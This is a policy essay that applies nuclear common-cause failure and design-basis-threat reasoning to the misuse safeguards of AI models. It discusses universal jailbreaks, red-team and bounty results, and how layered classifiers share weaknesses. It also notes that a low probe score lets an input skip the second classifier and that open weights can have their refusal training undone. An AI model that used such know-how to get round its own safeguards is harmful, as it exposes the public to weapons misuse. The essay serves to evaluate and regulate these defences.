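In January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread across the internet through a fault in Microsoft database software. It reached the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection to the owner's corporate network, which bypassed the firewall. From there it entered the plant network and infected an unpatched server, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Its traffic disabled a safety display system for nearly five hours and the plant's process computer for about six. The reactor was already shut down, and operators still had analog instruments.

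Nobody had aimed the worm at Davis-Besse. The owner had relied on a boundary between the plant and the outside world, but one forgotten connection bypassed it. The two computer systems failed on the same day for the same reason, so an analyst who had multiplied their individual failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both. The analog instruments kept working because they did not depend on the network.

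A worm that spreads indiscriminately resembles a natural hazard in some ways. Plants could count infections and estimate how often a worm gets through, although a new worm or a new connection would soon outdate the estimate. Stuxnet, the centrifuge attack that Young and Leveson used as an example, is much harder to treat this way.

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Its makers wrote it for the control equipment at one site, Iran's Natanz plant. They exploited several Windows faults that Microsoft had not yet corrected, and probably used a portable drive or a contractor's computer to get it into a network with no internet connection. The software changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. It also spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere, but generally did not interfere with industrial equipment that didn't match its target.

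An engineer with failure records from every other site that used the same type of controller would therefore have learned almost nothing about the danger at Natanz. Operators at the plant couldn't rely on the displays to reveal the problem, because the attackers had tampered with those too. A fault tree that gave separate probabilities to "centrifuge runs too fast" and "display gives a false reading" would have treated the two happening together as an unlikely coincidence, when the attackers had planned both.

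### Does diversity stop an attacker?

Equipment that differs in the right way can stop an attacker. If a relay circuit starts pump B, someone who remotely takes over pump A's software cannot use the same method on B. Even two digital controllers from different manufacturers may force the attacker to find two weaknesses instead of one.

But the attacker may be able to defeat both programs at once. Suppose he has a 10% chance of taking over each controller. If the attempts are independent, he has a 1% chance of taking over both. If technicians update both controllers from the same laptop, he can attack the laptop instead, and his chance of taking over both may be close to 10%. This is true even if separate teams wrote the programs in different languages.

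Diversity can even help an attacker who wants equipment to act at the wrong time. If either of two systems can shut down the reactor, he needs to control only one to cause a false shutdown. The second system makes the reactor more likely to shut down in an emergency, but it also gives him another way to interrupt normal operation.

Operators can use the manual controls in the control room when automatic systems fail, but the NRC's policy doesn't require these controls or the separate displays to be hardwired. If the separate display is digital and shares a maintenance account with the main one, an attacker might falsify both, and an operator who sees two normal readings has no reason to use the manual controls. A simple gauge connected directly to its own sensor would be harder to falsify remotely.

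The 2023 policy also creates a problem when an attacker is involved. In the valve example, the owner could avoid installing a backup because the valve fails only once in 100,000 years. An attacker who can open that valve through the plant network and trigger the software fault does not depend on either happening by chance. The bounding value of one in 100, though pessimistic for accidents, may therefore be far too low for an attack. A bounding analysis is valid for attacks only if the plant remains safe when both events happen together, or if separate protection prevents one person from causing both.

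An owner could check for this by drawing two diagrams, one showing which systems share software, specifications and suppliers, and the other showing which share networks, passwords, update tools and maintenance staff. Two controllers could look independent in one diagram but be closely connected in the other, so the owner would need both to know whether the backup works against accidents and attacks.

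### Cybersecurity in the 2026 proposals

The NRC is revising its digital safety and cybersecurity rules through separate projects. In December 2025 it proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the main engineering standard for reactor safety systems in place of a much older one (NRC, 2025). In March 2026 it released draft guidance titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

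The June 2026 security proposal also covers cybersecurity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a general move from prescriptive requirements to risk-informed, performance-based criteria. For cybersecurity, that could let owners spend less effort on devices whose loss would do little harm and more on the pump controllers.

Whether this improves security depends on how owners rank the devices. They could rank them by the damage someone could do by controlling each one. If they use the calculated core damage frequency instead, they will repeat the mistake of the owner who buys a third pump rather than separate locks. In that ranking, a very reliable controller that an attacker could disable with a stolen password might come near the bottom.

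## Are jailbreaks a form of common-cause failure?

AI developers seldom rely on a single safeguard to prevent misuse. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are AI systems that score a user's question or the model's answer and block it if the score is too high. They may also look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable models, describes these measures as complementary layers, much as reactor engineers describe defence in depth.

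A jailbreak that gets past every layer at once looks like a common-cause failure. Reactor analysis is useful for identifying what the layers have in common, but unreliable for estimating how often they will fail together, because people search for jailbreaks, share them and change them after each fix.

### One input for every user

A developer may run thousands of copies of a chatbot's model and filters, but they all have the same weaknesses, just as two pump controllers running the same program do. A jailbreak that works for one user will usually work for the others. A model's output is partly random, so the jailbreak may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, but a user can try again.

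A universal jailbreak also works across requests. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous scientific project has many steps, and an untrained person would need help with most of them.

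Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of this kind to suggest that safeguards could cut the help available for long projects by several orders of magnitude. They take the 60% from their most successful tester, present the model as an illustration, and list independence among its assumptions. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because an attacker who has one for the first step can also use it for the other nine.

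Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, because they are trained on similar data with similar methods. Sharma and colleagues mention well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without extra classifiers, although none of the successful attacks on their own system used these. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once broke a leading system in only ten minutes because the weakness was already public, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But companies share weaknesses only partially. AISI also found that some recent systems resist attack far better than others, and it attributes most of the difference to how much work each company has put into its defences.

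### Three filters in a row

Suppose that a developer installs three filters, and each misses 5% of ordinary harmful requests, meaning those from people who ask more or less plainly. If the filters fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's misses come from a shared cause, perhaps a gap in the examples the developer used to train all three. The share rises to 0.005 + 0.045³, which is about 0.0051, or one in 200. The developer could check this by sending the same ordinary requests through all three filters and counting. So far the method that engineers use for pumps works just as well for filters.

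Neither figure applies to an input that somebody has designed to pass all three. Such an input may get through every time, so the risk depends on whether anybody has found it and how many people use it.

The beta factor, the share of one filter's misses that also defeat the others, does not solve the problem. In the earlier example of three independent filters, somebody could find a jailbreak that always works and share it.

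| Stage | Harmful requests that use the jailbreak | Beta factor | Requests that get past all three, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discovery | None | 0 | 125 |
| A few people have it | 1% | 0.17 | About 10,100 |
| It spreads online | 10% | 0.69 | About 100,100 |
| After the repair | None | 0 | 125 |

In the second row, each filter misses the 1% of requests that use the jailbreak and 5% of the remaining 99%, a total of 5.95%. The jailbreak accounts for about 17% of those misses. Only the users' behaviour changes across the first three rows, not the filters, so a beta factor measured in any one month would have been badly wrong for the next.

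The last row may not stay true for long either. A plant owner who stops technicians from using the wrong oil has removed that cause of pump failure for good, but a developer who blocks a jailbreak may find a slightly different version in use the following week.

### Do real layers fail together?

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from their test programme. With no safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to 14%, a classifier on the user's input to 2%, and a second classifier on the model's output to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other layers.

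Judging whether the two classifiers fail independently requires both that fraction and the output classifier's record on all the attacks. If the output classifier stopped 95% of all the attacks when working alone but only 75% of those that got past the input classifier, then attacks that got past one classifier would be more likely to get past the other.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked at shared errors more directly. It compared three safeguards on about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had designed to draw out harmful information. Two were classifiers built from separate language models of different sizes. The third was a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the guarded model while it writes. The probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the probe with the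 larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less computation.

This is reasonable evidence that diversity helps when the safeguards measure different things. But the safeguards were trained on much the same examples, so they probably share any gaps in them. The attacks were also old, and nobody had designed them to defeat that pair.

The way a developer connects its safeguards can matter as much as how different they are. In the system that Anthropic built from these parts, the probe checks every exchange, and the classifier checks only those that the probe scores above a threshold, which were about 5.5% of exchanges in a month-long trial on real traffic. An input that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier, so the system has only one layer against it. The threshold can be strict because an exchange above it gets a second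 check rather than an automatic refusal. When both safeguards run, the system averages their scores, so a low enough score from one can offset a high score from the other. Two redundant pumps are different because either one can cool the core alone.

Ordinary software errors can also defeat good filters. One report in the trial by Sharma and colleagues looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a mistake in how they had installed the system. The output classifier worked, but after it flagged an answer, the software that should have acted on the flag could still send the user up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words).

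### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers often describe a component by its average time to failure. This measure makes little sense for deliberate attacks, because a system with many weaknesses can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort.

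Effort here can include money, hours, skill, and practice on a different system. It can also include a bribe, which takes no time but is more likely to work if it is larger. With a suitable measure of effort, an analyst could state the average effort to the next breach, or the probability that a system resists an attack of a given effort.

To turn this into breaches per year, the analyst needs to know how much effort attackers spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues left that question aside because they thought the data hard to get and found it more natural to treat resistance to a given effort as a property of the system. Separating the two questions would suit a licensing body, because an applicant can test how much effort its safeguards withstand but has little control over how many people attack them.

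Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and advised starting with systems of modest security, where researchers would see enough breaches to count. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) described a pilot experiment to test whether researchers could collect such data. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed with two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and rewards. AI developers now collect such data on a much larger scale by paying people to attack their models.

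### What the trials measured

For the first large trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count as a success. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for real use.

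Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-guarded model in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the attackers benefited from an automatic grader that showed at once whether an answer was good enough, and from classifiers that Anthropic did not update during the week.

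Cunningham and colleagues tested four later designs. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, again with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
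| One classifier that scores the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 queries would have uncovered 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This assumes discoveries arrive at random. The classifiers also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms between rounds.

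A zero in the last column means only that the bounty's participants found none. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Testing hours are also hard to interpret. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the person who found its one vulnerability took 30, so either figure could be reported as the effort to breach. The first includes people who may never have had a realistic chance, while the second leaves out everyone who tried and failed. An applicant who reported 1,736 hours would appear almost 60 times as secure as one who reported 30. The same problem applies to the 27 hours that testers took on average to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the previous generation.

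AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and it measures how long its specialists take to find one. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, the time rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours, and the second system required a new method. This is a large improvement, but an expert still needs only about a working day. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also warns that its measure records whether the model complies, not whether the answer is accurate or whether a beginner could use it.

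A system can be much easier to jailbreak on one subject than on another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Xander Davies contrasts the five hours needed for a jailbreak on biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI found that differences in scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so results for one model are weak evidence about its successor.

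A breach is also hard to define, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Claude Opus 4, using difficult but harmless science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore receive much worse advice than the model can give, although a later jailbreak might reduce its accuracy less.

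The newest evidence is mixed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, another attack may require mainly computing time, and expert hours measured before then could overstate the effort needed. However, Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model before its release in June 2026, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This is the developer's own account, and not finding a universal jailbreak has the same limits as evidence as the zeros in the table.

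### From hours to jailbreaks per month

Suppose that testers find a universal jailbreak after 1,000 expert hours on average, and that members of the public spend 10,000 hours a month looking for one. A simple division gives

10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10

discoveries a month. If discoveries arrive at random, the chance of a month without one is about one in 22,000. Even a system that looks strong in testing would then be open to attack most of the time, because the number of people looking is so large. But the calculation depends on several assumptions that may well be false.

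This estimate treats an hour of the public's time as equal to an hour of an expert's. If a public hour is worth a hundredth as much, the public would find one jailbreak every ten months. AISI's experience suggests that skill matters a great deal, since its specialists broke a leading system in hours, while hundreds of people in Anthropic's trials spent thousands of hours for one success or none. The systems and scoring differed, so nobody can calculate from these results exactly how many public hours equal one expert hour.

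The calculation also assumes that hours of work add up across people. If a jailbreak takes 30 hours of sustained work, 10,000 people who each try for one hour may find nothing, though they would do better if they posted their partial results online for others to continue. With a good automated tool, however, one person might do the equivalent of thousands of hours' work in a weekend.

If ten people each find a jailbreak, most of them may have found the same weakness, and one repair would then stop most of the jailbreaks. The average effort needed to find a jailbreak may also change after each repair. It could rise, because attackers tend to find the easiest weaknesses first, or fall, because they have learned how the system responds. Davies describes attackers and defenders as developing together, which is a good reason not to assume that a figure of 1,000 hours will still hold a year later.

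The estimate still helps show which assumptions matter. A regulator could reasonably reject the figure of ten and still conclude that a safeguard tested for only 1,000 hours has faced much less attack effort than it will in its first month of public use. The regulator would have to decide separately how much effort a licence should require.

### Dependencies, diversity and repair time

A reviewer could list what AI safeguards share without estimating any probabilities, as the plant owner could for the two pump controllers. Three filters might come from the same underlying model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a classifier can be another copy of the model it guards. The filters might also share training examples, the software that carries out a block, and an administrator's password. An attacker needs only one of these weak points, so the reviewer should ask, for each shared item, what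 would happen if it failed.

Using several different kinds of filter is also still worthwhile, as Gutfraind and Bier argued. But a developer can't claim a fixed reduction in risk for adding a second filter, as the owner of two truly independent pumps could for the second pump. A fairer test would give equally skilled testers the system with and without the second filter and compare how much effort they need to jailbreak it. They would have to attack the whole combination, because parts that work properly alone can have weaknesses together, as the Frontier Model Forum observes.

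The time a developer takes to repair a weakness may be the most useful thing to borrow from reactor practice. A broken standby pump is dangerous for as long as nobody notices and fixes it, and the same is true of a working jailbreak. Take the ten discoveries a month, assume that they are separate and random, and suppose that each works for three days. On average one is working at any moment, and at least one is working for

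1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

of the time. If the developer makes jailbreaks ten times harder to find, this falls to about 10%. If it leaves the difficulty alone and cuts the repair time from three days to three hours, it falls to about 4%. Fast repair helps most against somebody who needs assistance over several weeks. It does little about an attack that takes one afternoon, and the developer cannot take back answers that it has already given.

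A case from June 2026 shows what a repair involves. Amazon researchers reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company had nevertheless trained a new classifier by the end of June. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often.

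That 99% applies to the technique Amazon reported, and variations on it may succeed more often. The 18 days between the export controls and the announcement of the fix are an imperfect measure of repair speed, because nobody could use the model during that time and Anthropic was also working through the evidence with the government. A licensing body would learn more from drills in which testers find a new weakness in a running system and the regulator times the repair.

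Exposure to a jailbreak should be measured from when an attacker first has it, which may be long before the developer hears of it. Anthropic has promised to monitor the channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock and to start work immediately on the most severe ones. But most reports come from researchers and bounty hunters, and a criminal has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret. The developer would have to detect the criminal's jailbreak in its own traffic, perhaps because he triggered the classifiers many times before he succeeded.

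None of this helps with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI points out that users can switch off the added filters and cheaply undo the model's refusal training, and that the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls. A universal jailbreak for such a model keeps working on every copy already downloaded.

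## What adversary should AI misuse safeguards be tested against?

Hundreds of people attacked Anthropic's classifiers in its first two trials and found one universal jailbreak, while AISI's specialists have found one in every system they have tested. A regulator therefore learns little from a developer's report that its safeguards held unless the developer also states who attacked them. Nuclear regulators define a design-basis threat, the attacker that a site's armed guards must be able to stop. A body that licensed AI could similarly define a reference adversary's skill, resources, time and access, and judge every applicant's safeguards against it.

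### What the description has to state

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge of biology, and getting past the filters takes experience with jailbreaks. One attacker doesn't need both skills, because a biologist can use a jailbreak that somebody else wrote. The regulator would therefore also have to state whether the attacker starts with other people's findings.

An attacker with money can buy computing time, extra accounts and perhaps a jailbreak. Hours of work matter, and so does calendar time, because a project that runs for weeks gives the developer more chances to notice it. The number of accounts matters because a ban that would stop a person with one account only slows down a person with 50.

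An attacker's access can range from the public chat page to a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether. Programming interfaces, which let an attacker send thousands of automated requests, and fine-tuning services, which let customers train the model further, fall between these extremes.

Inside help is easy to overlook because it can come from people outside the developer's own staff. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began, which did not require any filter to fail.

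### An illustrative specification

The following adversary is invented, and a regulator might reasonably choose different figures. It applies to biological misuse of a model that runs only on the developer's own servers.

| Attribute | Illustrative reference adversary |
|---|---|
| Skill | Two people: one with a biology degree, one programmer who has jailbroken other chatbots |
| Money | $20,000 |
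| Time | Six weeks of full-time work, or 480 hours between them |
| Accounts | 50, opened under different names |
| Access | Public chat page and programming interface, without fine-tuning or weights |
| Inside help | A stolen login from one ordinary business customer, but no help from the developer's staff |
| Shared findings | Every jailbreak published before the test begins |

For the test, the regulator recruits 20 teams that fit this description. Each team works separately, attacking the version of the system that the developer intends to sell and trying to get answers to ten secret questions that follow the stages of one weapons project. The developer may ban accounts and repair weaknesses during the test, as it would in normal use. Graders compare the answers with those from the same model without safeguards. The system fails if any team gets usable answers to eight or more questions.

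A pass would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of the 20 teams had a 14% chance of breaking the system, it would still pass about one time in 20. The regulator would need 59 teams to rule out a chance above 5% with 95% confidence. The rule can also be too harsh, because a system that each team had only a 2% chance of breaking would fail the test about a third of the time. A developer should be able to make repairs and apply again, but the regulator would have to count the attempts, because a system with the 14% weakness would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

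Twenty teams would work up to 9,600 hours, well above the estimated total in Anthropic's first trial. The regulator would also have to vet the testers or use harmless questions that the filters treat like dangerous ones, since a successful team would otherwise have instructions for a weapon.

### Whom developers have in mind

Most large developers publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the safety policies of 12 companies, nine of which set such thresholds. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Several of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mention a kind of person:

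| Developer and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Novice" actors making known weapons | Experts making a highly dangerous new one |
| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill making a known weapon, or an expert making a new one | Someone of low skill making a known weapon, or an expert making a highly dangerous new one |

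These are the people whom the model could help if it had no safeguards. They are not reference adversaries, because a threshold doesn't specify how good they are at jailbreaking. Skill also matters in opposite ways when rating a model and a safeguard. Microsoft counts a model as more dangerous if it can help a less skilled person make a known weapon, but a safeguard is better if it stops a more skilled attacker. A developer that tested its filters only against the novices in its thresholds would not learn whether they stop a novice who downloads an expert's jailbreak.

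OpenAI has since published a *Frontier Governance Framework* with risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four main risks in the EU code.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, comes closer to describing an attacker. It assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities depend on how Meta releases the model. If the model stays on Meta's servers, the attackers have a programming interface and the best current jailbreaking methods, manual and automated. If Meta releases the weights or offers fine-tuning, they can also retrain the model. The framework specifies the attackers' access and techniques but not their hours, budget or number of accounts.

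Meta also gives an example pass mark, which is rare. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% of the time under a typical collection of jailbreaks. Meta calls these numbers illustrative and may raise them for more dangerous models.

The missing attributes could decide whether 40% is strict or lenient. A model that only just reached it could give a harmful answer 60% of the time. At that rate, the attacker in the earlier ten-step example, who had one try per step, got all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. With three tries per step, he would get each answer 94% of the time and all ten about 52% of the time, if the tries are independent and he can recognise a good answer. He could keep trying if he had many accounts, but not if Meta banned him after his first request.

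To assess cyberattack risk, Meta first tests the model's ability by giving it ten tries at simple hacking puzzles. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, the model needs no special safeguards against intrusion. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests are complete. In one of these, the model must break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. A model that passes would need safeguards, but these tests don't measure how well those safeguards resist a criminal who wants to use the model.

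This kind of vagueness is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Totals ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But the written policies matter because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own, and it will be hard to show that a developer broke its policy on attackers if the policy never specifies one.

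### Theft of model weights and official guidance

For the theft of model weights, a graded list of attackers has existed since 2024. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One non-specialist for several days | Up to $1,000 |
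| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable hacker for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | About 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

A licensing body could use the same format for jailbreaks, since it already covers skill, money and time. It would need different figures, because a thief has to break into a guarded network, while a jailbreaker already has an account and is allowed to type anything. The illustrative team's budget would put it just above level 2, yet it might do serious harm if the filters were poor. The two lists would also have to be consistent, because an applicant may assume that its misuse attacker does not have the model's weights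 only if its security can stop the thieves who might pass them on.

The EU code of practice requires developers to specify an attacker for their security measures but not for their misuse safeguards. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and developers define them mainly by what the model can do.

In its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), AISI asks developers to start by stating which risks their safeguards address, who they expect to attack them, and what they are assuming. The developer then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are good enough, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. This gives a reviewer a written description of the attacker. But the developer chooses that attacker, so two applicants with equally good safeguards could report very different results. The NRC avoids this problem by defining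 the same threat for all comparable plants.

### The example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, takes a different approach. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be too dangerous to release without safeguards, and show how it might argue that the safeguards make the risk low. The argument runs roughly as follows:

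1. The developer hires a red team, people who play the attackers, and measures how much effort they need to get harmful requests past the safeguards.
2. It feeds the result into an "uplift model". This combines the extra effort with estimates of how many people attempt such an attack, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed with and without the assistant.
3. It compares the resulting risk with the limit it has set.
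4. After release it keeps looking for new jailbreaks and updates the estimate. If the risk rises towards the limit, it has to respond before the limit is reached.
5. It combines these steps into a safety case that a reviewer can check claim by claim.

An invented example shows what the model does. Suppose that 200 people a year try to make a certain weapon. Without AI, one in 10,000 succeeds, which gives 0.02 successes a year. If all of them had the assistant without safeguards, one in 1,000 would succeed, and the figure would be 0.2. The red team finds that getting round the safeguards takes 60 hours, and experts think that nine people in ten would give up or get caught first. Then 20 people get the help and 180 do not:

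(20 × 0.001) + (180 × 0.0001) = 0.038 successes a year.

The assistant adds 0.018 successes a year with safeguards and 0.18 without them. If somebody posts a working jailbreak, nobody has to spend the 60 hours, and the safeguards achieve nothing for as long as it works. The added risk then returns to 0.18. If such jailbreaks circulate for a tenth of the year, the added risk averages about 0.034, nearly double the rate with safeguards. Watching for new jailbreaks after release is therefore a central part of the case.

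A regulator learns what the hours of testing imply about risk, which a plain count of hours would not show. The weakness is the second step, where almost every number except the red team's is a guess about people's intentions and patience. Murray and colleagues had trouble finding even nine experts to supply such guesses for cybercrime. A licensing body could use the first and fourth steps without the second. It would specify the attacker, require the applicant to show that the safeguards withstand that attacker, and leave the number of attackers out of the decision. It would lose the estimate of total risk, but applicants could no longer pass by assuming that few people will try.

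### What American proposals contain about attackers

Most American proposals to license or test advanced AI specify the harm to prevent or the agency in charge, but not what kind of attacker to defend against.

The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. It calls for red teams to try the kinds of jailbreak that people can be expected to use, but the department would have to decide how skilled and persistent the teams should be.

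The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require transparency reports, whistleblower protections and reporting of serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The Act would also let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models, according to Kyler's (2026) newspaper column *Legislation to control AI is promising*. A model's risk depends partly on who might get around its safeguards, so officials would need some description of an attacker to use that power consistently.

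Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop a model by showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours.

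These are limits on harm, and a judge could not apply them to misuse without assuming a particular attacker. Suppose specialists jailbreak a model in seven hours and get advice that could help somebody kill 100 people. The developer could argue that no real criminal has the specialists' skill, and the department could reply that one of the specialists might sell the method. If the law defined a reference adversary, both sides would at least be arguing about the same attacker.

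On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Federal testers would be well placed to test every developer's safeguards against the same attacker.

Representative Ro Khanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have instead called for a new commission like the NRC. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, would give it powers to investigate, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models. His 16 points, which he calls preliminary, concern the agency's design, so they don't cover how to judge a safeguard.

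*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, borrows most openly from nuclear practice. It proposes a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels, with required safeguards at each level. Federal agencies and national laboratories would publish the scale within six months. Examiners working inside the companies would then test whether each model's safeguards match its level and protect it from theft and misuse.

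The Department of Energy assigns nuclear hazard categories mainly by how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far the harm from a release could spread. It describes attackers separately, in a design-basis threat. An AI hazard scale could rank models by what they would do for a user without safeguards, much as the capability thresholds do. But an examiner deciding whether a level-three model was adequately protected against misuse would also need a design-basis threat for AI, and the November paper does not propose one.

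None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

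Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI and strong requirements for third-party evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Based on Lau and colleagues' seat counts, an override would need every Democrat plus 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

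### The June 2026 restrictions

The government has already restricted a model because of a weakness in its safeguards. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers reported that they had bypassed the model's safeguards.

Officials did not publish a description of the attacker they had in mind, if they had one. The controls identified people of concern by who they were, in this case by nationality. The NRC rejected that approach for reactors, and a chatbot's developer is no better able than a reactor guard to tell whom an intruder works for.

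A reference adversary might have changed the argument. Amazon's researchers were professionals, and a regulator could have tested whether the illustrative team of two could find the same bypass in 480 hours. Anthropic's defence, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, is reasonable, but it concerns the harm from a successful attack, not how hard the attack was. Officials could accept it and still conclude that the safeguards were too easy to evade.

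The wider process is no clearer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) says the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI on 1 June, the day before OpenAI's proposal. The order set up a classified framework for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that at the end of July it was still uncertain which models the reviews would cover, how they would work and whether they were truly voluntary. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI was arguing for minimum federal standards, so it had an interest in contrasting them with the existing process.

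### Keeping the description up to date

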